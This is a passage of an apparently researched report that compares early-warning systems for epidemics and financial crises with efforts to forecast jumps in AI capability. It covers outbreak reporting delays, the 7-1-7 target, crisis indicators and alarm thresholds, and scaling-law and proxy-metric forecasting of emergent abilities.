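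The declaration itself added a further delay. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. WHO's committee could only recommend declaring an emergency or not declaring one. It had no intermediate warning equivalent to a tsunami watch.

The longest delay was in the response. The declaration of 30 January was the highest alert WHO could issue, but many governments took concerted action only in March, when cases were already widespread or hospitals were filling up. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It explained that governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and that waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the severity was uncertain.

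Some governments acted much earlier on the same public information, which shows that it was good enough to act on. Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before confirming its first case. Singapore set up a task force of several ministries the day before its first case. Countries that had been through SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, were more likely to act early, and the panel found that early responders generally had fewer deaths per head. But the panel had picked its 28 countries partly for their good, bad or middling results, and they differed in many ways besides speed, so the comparison can't prove that acting early reduced deaths.

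Governments that waited for clearer evidence often chose a poor indicator, such as hospital admissions, which rise only after infections have been spreading for some time. Many countries also began by testing only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so most of the cases they found were travellers, and local spread looked rarer than it was.

### The duty to notify and the reasons to keep quiet

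The International Health Regulations, which are legally binding on nearly every country, require a government to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. It must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four conditions: serious health impact, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

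*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that timely reporting takes both the capacity to detect an outbreak and the willingness to reveal it. In Kluberg and colleagues' data, the median time for outbreaks in the least democratic quarter of the sample was 10 days to discovery but 32.5 days to a public report. In the most democratic quarter, it was 17 and 23 days. These figures only hint that some governments knew about outbreaks long before they told anyone, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and there is no steady trend across the four groups.

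The current regulations, which took effect in June 2007, don't seem to have made disclosure much faster. Kluberg and colleagues found that discovery was significantly quicker after that date, but public communication was not. The improvement in discovery was larger when they divided the data at 2005, two years before the rules applied, so the 2003 SARS epidemic and the spread of the internet may explain much of it.

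A common objection to the duty is that a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists it might have kept by staying quiet. The regulations are meant to prevent this by discouraging unwarranted restrictions, but 174 countries, territories and areas had limited travel by 23 March 2020, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Some scholars consider the indiscriminate border closures a breach of the regulations, and others defend them as necessary to control infection. Either way, a health minister deciding whether to report the next outbreak can't rely on the regulations to keep other countries' borders open.

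The Independent Panel estimated that South Korea lost $2.6 billion in tourism in 2015, after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome with only 185 cases. Reporting the outbreak did not necessarily cause that loss, since tourists would also have stayed away if the news had leaked. It is hard to measure how often fear of such losses delays a report, because a government that hides an outbreak for this reason is unlikely to admit it.

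Media scanning makes an outbreak harder to hide for long, which weakens the incentive to try. In Wuhan, the press obtained the hospital notice within a day. An AI developer can keep an unreleased model's capabilities secret for longer, so its disclosure duties matter more.

Amendments to the regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert, require each country to have a national authority that coordinates implementation, and create a committee of member countries that can help with implementation but cannot enforce compliance. Negotiators rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing emergency level, so WHO still has no formal alert for events that may become emergencies.

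The amendments do little to stop governments from punishing countries that report outbreaks. Governments can still impose their own travel and trade measures, although WHO's director-general can now help them settle disputes over them. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, seven of them because they first needed parliamentary approval.

### Measuring performance instead of preparedness

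Before 2020, governments and researchers judged epidemic readiness mostly by whether a country had laws, laboratories, plans and trained staff. WHO collected countries' own assessments, outside experts carried out voluntary evaluations, and academics compiled the Global Health Security Index. The Independent Panel found that none of these measures predicted how well countries did against COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on the index but scored zero for public confidence in government. The panel thought the measures took too little account of trust, political leadership and the ability to act fast. Its comparison is imperfect because it used reported deaths, and countries differed in how completely they recorded deaths.

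The 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, measures speed in real outbreaks instead. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible public health authority within one more day. The authorities then have seven days to complete seven early actions, such as sending out an investigation team, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public. Completing all seven is a sign that the response is properly under way, though the outbreak may not be over.

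Bochner and colleagues tested the target on events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials used the records to establish the dates and held workshops to agree on what had caused delays. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues later applied the target to Thailand in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (2026).

| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
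|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The table can't show whether Thailand's system is better. Officials in the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable data, while Thailand included every infectious disease event that met its national criteria and had the necessary dates. The diseases also differed. In the five-country study, none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease met the full target, compared with six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever.

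Thailand met each target in at least 73% of events, but met all three in only half. Detection was the weak point for the country's most dangerous diseases. Authorities responded to 99% of events involving these diseases on time but detected only 71% on time, so more money for response teams would do little to reduce delays.

In the five countries, 80% of responses began within a day of notification, but fewer than half were complete within a week. Delays in detection arose most often in clinics and communities, while delays in notification and response were more common in district and provincial offices. Knowing where delays arise helps a government decide where to spend money next, and a preparedness score would not have shown this.

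An AI version of 7-1-7 would need comparable dates for each dangerous capability: when a model first had it, when someone first recorded it, when a body able to act heard about it, and when protective measures were in place. The first date would often be an estimate made months later, as it is for outbreaks. Still, a record of these dates would show whether time was being lost in testing, disclosure or government offices.

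Meeting a fixed target doesn't guarantee a positive margin. A country that only just meets 7-1-7 takes 15 days from the start of an outbreak to complete its early response. In the first week of March 2020, the US epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days, and at that rate an outbreak grows almost fiftyfold in 15 days. Deadlines for AI would have to depend on how soon each capability could cause harm, not only on how fast institutions can comfortably work.

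## Financial crisis warning: choosing indicators and setting the alarm level

Economists try to warn of a financial crisis before it starts, whereas tsunami centres and epidemiologists look for events already under way. The signs economists watch, such as fast-growing debt and rising house prices, also appear in many years when no crisis follows, so much of their work has gone into deciding how strong a sign must be before anyone acts on it. They can test their answers on a few dozen past crises.

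### The signals method

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a simple method for warning of crises in which a currency's value collapses or the central bank rapidly uses up the foreign reserves that defend it. The method tracks a set of indicators, including exports and the exchange rate's distance from its trend, and gives each one a threshold. When an indicator crosses its threshold, that counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. If no crisis follows in that time, the signal was a false alarm.

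Berg and Pattillo (1999) explain in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* that the threshold is a percentile. For example, credit growth might give a signal whenever it is in the top 20% of a country's own record. The same rule can then cover countries with very different normal credit growth.

Researchers sort every period into a two-by-two table, according to whether the alarm rang and whether a crisis followed. Suppose they have 200 country-years (one country observed for one year), of which 20 came just before a crisis:

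| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rang | 15 | 36 |
| Alarm did not ring | 5 | 144 |

Four figures follow from the table:

hit rate = 15 / 20 = 75%

false alarm rate = 36 / 180 = 20%

noise-to-signal ratio = 20% / 75% = 0.27

share of alarms that were right = 15 / 51 = 29%

A noise-to-signal ratio of 1 would make the alarm useless, because it would be as likely to ring in a calm year as before a crisis. A ratio of 0.27 is much better, but 71% of the alarms were still false because crises are rare. The chance of a crisis was 10% in a year picked at random, 29% after an alarm and 3% when the alarm did not ring. An official who hears this alarm should therefore think a crisis is about three times as likely as usual, but still less likely than not.

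Kaminsky and her co-authors set each indicator's threshold at the level that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise for 23 countries, using data from 1970 to April 1995, only eight of the 15 original indicators were informative. The best was the exchange rate's deviation from trend, with a ratio of 0.25. Stock prices had a ratio of 1.59, which means they were more likely to signal a crisis in calm months than in the months before one.

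### Choosing a threshold

The threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio is not always the best one. Suppose that in the invented example, a stricter threshold makes the alarm go off before only 8 of the 20 crises and in 9 of the 180 calm years. The hit rate falls to 40% and the false alarm rate to 5%, so the ratio improves from 0.27 to 0.13. But the alarm now misses 12 crises instead of five. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed crisis does compared with a false alarm.

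Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, included that preference in their ranking of indicators for 18 developed countries. A number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the policymaker puts on missed crises:

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

A policymaker without an indicator can limit the loss to θ by never sounding an alarm, or to 1 − θ by always sounding one. The *usefulness* of an indicator is the smaller of these two losses minus the loss from using the indicator. If the result is negative, the policymaker would do better to ignore the indicator.

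| Weight on missed crises (θ) | Usefulness of the loose alarm | Usefulness of the strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 0.7 | 0.065 | −0.135 |

With the same data, a policymaker who mainly fears false alarms should use the strict threshold, and one who mainly fears missed crises should use the loose one. The weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of events. A θ of 0.5 gives the two rates equal weight, so with nine calm years for every pre-crisis year, it treats one missed pre-crisis year as being as bad as nine false alarms.

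Researchers often don't know what the policymaker prefers. They can still compare indicators by plotting each one's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic). The loose and strict alarms are two points on one such curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an uninformative indicator and 1 for a perfect one, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period has a more alarming reading than a randomly chosen calm one. The area makes indicators easy to compare, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that gives a false alarm in 90% of calm years.

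*Early warning indicators of banking crises*, by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, uses British data on debt to illustrate the trade-off between catching crises and avoiding false alarms. A threshold of 9 catches both British crises in the sample, in 1991 and 2007. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but above 11.5 it misses the 2007 crisis and the hit rate drops to 50%. With only two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so researchers have to pool data from many countries to draw a useful curve.

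### Testing on crises the model has not seen

Berg and Pattillo tested how well the signals method would have worked for someone using it just before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, because someone working in April 1997 could not yet know whether later signals were right. They then combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with better records, and scored the resulting forecasts for the following period.

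An alarm set to go off at a crisis probability of 50% did so in only 6 of 460 country-months. Five of the six alarms were right, but 122 of the months came before a crisis, so the hit rate was 4%. With the threshold at 25%, the hit rate rose to 25%, and 63% of the alarms were false. The noise-to-signal ratio works out at about 0.61, more than double that of the best single indicator in the earlier data. The alarms still carried some information, since a crisis followed the other 37%, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm.

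The model was also only partly right about which countries were in danger. Its estimated probability of a crisis stayed below 17% throughout 1996 for Thailand and Indonesia, and both had a crisis the next year. The estimates were consistently above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which Berg and Pattillo did not count as crisis countries. Edison was somewhat more positive in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, finding that a version of the method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

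The two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested did worse. One, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, explained 69% of the variation in how badly the 1995 crises hit 20 countries, but its best version explained only 5% of the variation in the 1997 rankings. Tornell later made small changes to the model and reported good "predictions" of 1997 from 1994 data. But the 1997 results were already known, and a researcher who tries enough small changes can find some that fit. Berg and Pattillo concluded that only events after a model's design provide a tough enough test. Google Flu Trends failed the same kind of test after it launched.

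### Debt as a warning of banking crises

Later research has focused more on banking crises and debt. Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) tested two main indicators. The *credit-to-GDP gap* is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and its long-run trend. The *debt-service ratio* is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. They calculated the trends and averages only from earlier data, as a policymaker would have to.

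Each threshold was the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of crises. A credit gap of 9 percentage points gave a warning within the three years before 80% of 30 crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.26. A debt-service ratio 1.8 points above its 20-year average did so for 68% of 28 crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22. As a rule of thumb, a crisis followed about half the time once an indicator passed its threshold.

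The best indicator may depend on how much notice the policymaker needs. For the debt-service ratio, the area under the ROC curve was 0.84 one quarter before a crisis but only 0.69 three years before. The credit gap was almost as informative three years before a crisis (0.77) as one quarter before (0.80), although the differences between the two indicators were not statistically significant. Property prices were most informative two years before a crisis, at 0.72. Their score one quarter before was 0.43, no better than chance, because prices had often started to fall by then.

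An alarm based on current property prices could therefore switch off just before the crisis. Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, argue for judging indicators on whether their signals are stable and well timed, as well as accurate. Aldasoro and colleagues avoided the problem by checking whether property prices had been unusually high at any time in the previous three years. Adding this condition and lowering the debt threshold cut the debt-service alarm's noise-to-signal ratio from 0.22 to 0.12.

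These figures probably overstate the indicators' performance somewhat. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same crises they then tested them on, and in the sample where all the main indicators were available, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the 2008 global crisis. They also counted a crisis as predicted if the alarm went off at least once in the 12 quarters before it. An alarm that went off at random in one quarter out of five would pass that test 93% of the time. Credit gaps change slowly and can stay on one side of a threshold for years, so they are much less likely to pass by chance. But the 80% is not comparable with Berg and Pattillo's 25%, which is a share of months.

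The credit gap also tends to signal a crisis five to seven years ahead. The scoring rule counts those early signals as false, although the danger was real.

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found stronger evidence by combining debt with asset prices from the start. They used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country was in the "red zone" for business lending if its business debt growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its share price growth was in the top third. The household version used household debt and house prices.

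In normal times, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. In the red zone it was 45% for business lending and 37% for households. The chance of a crisis within one year was only 13% or 14% in the red zone, so governments usually had time to act. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before the crisis that began in 2007.

Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone". The false alarm rate below is the share of years without a new crisis that had an alarm in the previous three years.

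| Alarm | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Alarms followed by a crisis within three years | Average time from first alarm to crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zone for both businesses and households | 16% | 3% | 79% | 3.0 years |
| Red zone for businesses | 40% | 11% | 45% | 2.9 years |
| Red zone for either | 64% | 21% | 36% | 3.6 years |
| Yellow zone for either | 82% | 59% | 20% | 6.3 years |

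Even the yellow zone missed nine crises, seven of which came soon after an earlier one, before debt and prices had time to build up again. Both zones are also based only on a country's own data. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007 but had a crisis in 2008. When the researchers added the share of other countries in the red zone, Germany's estimated risk rose to 37%.

To check for hindsight bias, Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the cut-offs for each year from data available at the time. The red zone then added 34 percentage points to the three-year crisis risk for business lending, down from 38 in the main analysis, and 24 for household lending, down from 30. The pattern also remained when they ended the data in 2000. These checks are better evidence than a good fit to known crises, but the researchers still designed the red zone after 2008, so it has not yet been tested on a new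 wave of crises, the test Berg and Pattillo used.

### From the alarm to a capital requirement

Bank regulators use the credit gap to help set the *countercyclical capital buffer*, which requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money during a credit boom so that they can absorb larger losses in a bust. Under the guide from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, the buffer starts when the gap passes 2 percentage points and rises steadily to a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. A gap of 6 points would mean a buffer of 1.25%. National regulators can depart from the guide.

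Because the requirement rises gradually, the exact threshold matters less. A small error in measuring the gap changes the requirement slightly, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule the same error could determine whether banks had to raise any capital. A gradual response suits this indicator because, as Aldasoro and colleagues caution, the best threshold can vary by a few points depending on the method.

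Critics have several objections to the credit gap. The guide is based on research that tested indicators one at a time, though debt and property prices work better together. The same thresholds apply to every country, because no single country has had enough crises to estimate its own. The trend also moves so slowly that a large boom distorts it for years. Spain's gap was minus 50.7 points in June 2017, almost a decade after its boom ended. Debt there would have had to rise by more than 50% of GDP relative to its trend to reach the guide's threshold for any buffer, even though a much smaller boom could have been dangerous.

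Greenwood and colleagues estimated how readily governments should act. They put the total cost of a crisis at 150% of one year's GDP. Suppose strong early action would make a crisis 30% less severe, but would lower GDP by 1% for two years if no crisis was coming. The best threshold would then catch 68% of crises, and about 31% of its alarms would be right. In their model, almost never acting made sense only if the same action reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2% or less.

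The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 30%, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much early action helps. They also found that economic growth was roughly normal after red-zone alarms that weren't followed by a crisis, and took this as a hint that false alarms do little economic harm. But they measured growth whether or not the government had responded to the alarm, so the result doesn't show the cost of raising interest rates or capital requirements unnecessarily.

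### When people respond to the indicator

An indicator can stop working once people know others are watching it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. The economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection, that patterns in past data may break down when policy changes because people change their behaviour in response.

Berg and Pattillo point out that governments tend to watch the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. They may then keep those indicators in the safe range while trouble builds elsewhere. If investors all treat one number as a sign of danger, a bad reading can also make them pull out their money and cause a crisis that might not otherwise have happened.

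More accurate forecasting doesn't solve this problem. *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that the economists Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton built from 14 years of data on investors' holdings. The data ended in 2019, but the model accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020. Coppola warns that if regulators relied on such a model, some investors might buy the assets it marked as vulnerable, expecting a rescue, and others might move their risks to where regulators see less. Central banks do not yet regulate this way, so these effects remain hypothetical.

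The capital buffer has a version of the second weakness. The credit gap includes loans from all kinds of lenders, but only banks have to hold the buffer. If lending moves to investment funds, the credit gap still counts it, but the buffer covers less of it. In AI, developers can weaken the indicator itself by training their models to do well on a particular benchmark.

Preventing a crisis can also make a correct warning look wrong. Tsunami centres don't have this problem, because an evacuation doesn't stop the wave. Suppose governments in the invented example had acted on the 15 correct alarms and prevented five of the crises. The table would then show 10 hits and 41 false alarms. The hit rate would fall from 75% to 67%, and the share of alarms that were right from 29% to 20%, although the alarm was as good as before. If governments had prevented all 15 crises, the hit rate would be zero.

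Hong Kong shows how hard it is to tell whether an alarm was false. Its credit gap was 30.7 in June 2017, more than three times the BIS alarm level, and no banking crisis followed within three years, so the scoring rule counts it as a false alarm. But the Hong Kong authorities had raised the capital buffer to its 2.5% maximum by January 2019, and nobody can tell from the record whether the buffer helped to prevent a crisis or no crisis was coming.

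Researchers can reduce the problem by testing indicators on periods before anyone acted on them, which most of the crisis data allow. For later periods, they would need to record what governments did after each alarm and compare countries that acted with similar countries that did not.

### Too few jumps to test an AI alarm

Thirty to fifty crises are enough for a rough test. The business red zone caught 20 of 50 crises. If we treat the crises as independent, its true hit rate is probably between 28% and 54%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of them happened together in 2008.

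Researchers might agree on only a few past jumps in AI capability, and they still dispute whether the one in spring 2026 was a single step or part of an acceleration. If they settled on three, an alarm that rang before all of them would have a hit rate of 100%, but an alarm that catches only half of all jumps would also have a one in eight chance of ringing before all three.

Searching for indicators after the event makes this worse. If a researcher tries 100 worthless indicators, each with a 20% chance of giving an alarm before any given jump, the chance that at least one gave an alarm before all three jumps is about 55%. That indicator would have a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.2, better than the BIS credit gap, but it would not help predict the next jump.

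The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, because most months have no jump. The operators of an AI warning system could therefore learn fairly soon how often it gives false alarms, but they would still largely be guessing what share of jumps it would catch. Simulations like those of Ho and colleagues can supply more jumps, but they test an indicator only against the kinds of jump that researchers thought to simulate.

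## Judging whether a capability jump can be forecast

Because there are so few past jumps to learn from, forecasters look for a measure that changes steadily as AI models grow and try to use it to predict what the next model will be able to do. The best-known candidate is training loss, which is very predictable. But it measures how well a model predicts text in general, and ability at a particular task can change much less smoothly.

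### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss on each token depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.11 at 90%. The training loss is the average over a very large number of tokens. *Scaling laws* describe how this average falls as developers add data, computation or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the simplest version, every tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by the same percentage. Researchers count training computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, noted that the loss curves span more than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten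 million).

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while one ability appears abruptly, because a single ability affects very little of the text. If one token in a million came from an arithmetic problem, suddenly learning arithmetic might lower the average loss by only a few millionths.

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, when the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOPs. Using one family's threshold to predict the other's would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about five.

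Failure in the largest available model was also easy to misread. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the suggested redesign, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

### Are the jumps produced by the metric?

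Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of completing the task is the reliability of one step multiplied by itself 50 times:

success = (step reliability)⁵⁰

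| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A small rise in the reliability of each step, from 95% to 99%, makes success on a 50-step task almost eight times as likely. Small tests can make this improvement look more sudden than it is. A model with a 0.5% success rate will fail all of 100 attempts about 60% of the time, so researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

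Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a suitable metric.

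Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They agreed that strict marking could hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while scores were still flat. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

Two later replies reported evidence of thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) described a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers. That is a real threshold, but the problem is artificial, so we can't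 infer from it how many useful abilities have one.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) identifies another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model that gives the correct answer a 40% probability gets the question right if each of the three wrong answers has 20%, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the correct answer.

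The metric argument explains many of the early examples, especially arithmetic, but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on one metric but gradual on a finer one. For a warning system, it matters more whether someone could have measured the finer metric beforehand.

### How predictable task scores are now

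Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how often task scores follow a predictable path. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On other tasks, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment also affected the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense followed a smooth trend in one study but an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

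But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks did scale predictably with the training budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate scores. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they classed a steep S-curve as irregular even though another method might have fitted it. The average error over 66 tasks can also be low despite a large miss on the one task that jumps. By August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still described well-chosen metrics as reducing irregular scaling but not eliminating it.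 It also reported that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, a condition that is hard to meet for developers who keep improving their data.

### Predictable but still sudden

Even when a better metric makes progress predictable, the practical effect can be abrupt. An intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. A forecaster who tracked step reliability could see the ability coming, but the network's owner would still see attacks go from nearly always failing to usually working.

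The forecaster would also need to measure step reliability very precisely. A forecast of 98% per step, give or take one point, means a success rate on the whole task of anywhere from 22% to 61%.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, because steps differ in difficulty and models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length suggest that a model's weak points matter as well as its average reliability. The formula is better for showing how steep a rise could be than for predicting when it will happen.

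### Three ways to look ahead

**Smoother proxy scores** measure partial progress in models that still fail the task. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence their choice of words. Small models then score above zero, and more help raises scores in much the same way as more training. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to both:

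score ≈ σ(a × scale + b × hint + c)

Here σ is the logistic function from the capabilities index, and the full version adds a floor and a ceiling. To forecast a larger model's normal score, the researchers enter its scale and set the hint to zero. Suppose showing an extra tenth of the solution helps as much as ten times the computation. A model that needs to see half the solution would then need about 100,000 times the computation to do as well without help.

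Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead have models read an expert's solution and record measures at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model may recognise the right next step well before it can solve the whole problem.

**Fitting a trend across existing models** requires no new training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in 77 public models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used those factors to predict scores on harder tasks, including four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

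Fine-tuning a smaller model, which means training it further on examples of the task, can bring out an ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the ability first appeared in weaker models when they used more examples. They fitted a curve to results from different numbers of examples, then extended it back to the handful a user might put in a prompt to estimate the training loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

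| Study | Forecast made from | Forecast of | Range in training computation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | One larger model's score on school maths problems | 1,000 times | Under 3 points, against 13 for a standard scaling law |
| Patel and colleagues | Early versions of one model | Its final scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks | 18 times | 2.4 points, against 5.5 to 5.9 for older methods |
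| Ruan and colleagues | 47 weaker models | Scores of 30 stronger models | From at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs to the larger models then available | Much lower squared error than forecasts from computation alone |
| Snell and colleagues | Early versions of a small model | Loss at which four abilities appear | 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on the task | Under 0.1 in loss |

If a developer quadrupled its computation each year, a forecast with a fourfold range would give about a year's notice, and one with a 1.9-fold range would give less than six months. A thousandfold range would in theory give five years. But van Adrichem and colleagues achieved it on one benchmark and for one family of models trained with the same recipe, and few developers will keep to one recipe for five years.

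Some of the results behind these averages were also weak. Patel and colleagues compared three methods on ten benchmarks, and theirs was the most accurate on only five. On one benchmark it missed by 6.9 points, while a simple fit to computation was almost exact. The hinted forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points on that family when the researchers averaged repeated training runs, but were off by 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size. Across all the families and benchmarks tested, though, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

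Most of these forecasts were of results that already existed. But Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and they report that the predictions held up. Their check is closer to the test that Berg and Pattillo wanted for crisis models. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

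Most of these methods require early versions of a large model or small models built to the same recipe, so developers are better placed than outsiders to use them. Outsiders can fit curves across public models, but only if at least some of those models already score above chance on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used models that scored more than 10 points below GPT-4 to successfully predict its scores on two tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The other three studies did not test agents. None of the methods can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

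### Whether tipping-point signals apply to AI

Some complex systems show general signs of weakness before they change abruptly, which might seem to offer a warning that requires no list of abilities. For example, fertiliser from nearby farms may slowly build up in a clear lake. At first, the water clears within a day of a storm. Later it takes a week, then a month, until one storm leaves the lake permanently murky.

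A simple equation shows why slower recovery and rising variance go together:

tomorrow's deviation = φ × today's deviation + a random shock

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one day. A disturbance halves in a day when φ is 0.5, but takes almost a week to halve when φ is 0.9. Disturbances therefore pile up at 0.9, and the variance is about four times as high as at 0.5.

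The equation applies only if the system has a stable state to return to and slow pressure is weakening its ability to recover. Someone must also measure the system often enough to see each recovery. If a single large shock causes the change, the warning signs may never appear.

The AI frontier doesn't meet these conditions. Capability has been climbing, so it has no normal level to return to after a disturbance, and new frontier models usually arrive too far apart to give a useful series. Test scores can also become more variable simply because a model's success rate moves closer to 50%. On a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves a score by about 2 points when the true success rate is 5%, and by 5 points when it is 50%. This variation peaks halfway through a jump, which is too late for a warning.

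A single training run is a better candidate for tipping-point signals, because developers can measure it thousands of times and watch the loss recover from disturbances. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even when researchers use continuous internal measures. But an abrupt internal change gives warning only if it comes before the ability, or if something measurable comes before the change. Developers also adjust training settings during a run, which can alter the variance by itself. To treat slower recovery as a warning sign, they would have to show that it preceded jumps in some runs and was absent in runs without jumps. Until then, tipping-point signals are a research idea and shouldn't trigger an alarm.

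### Jumps that come from new methods

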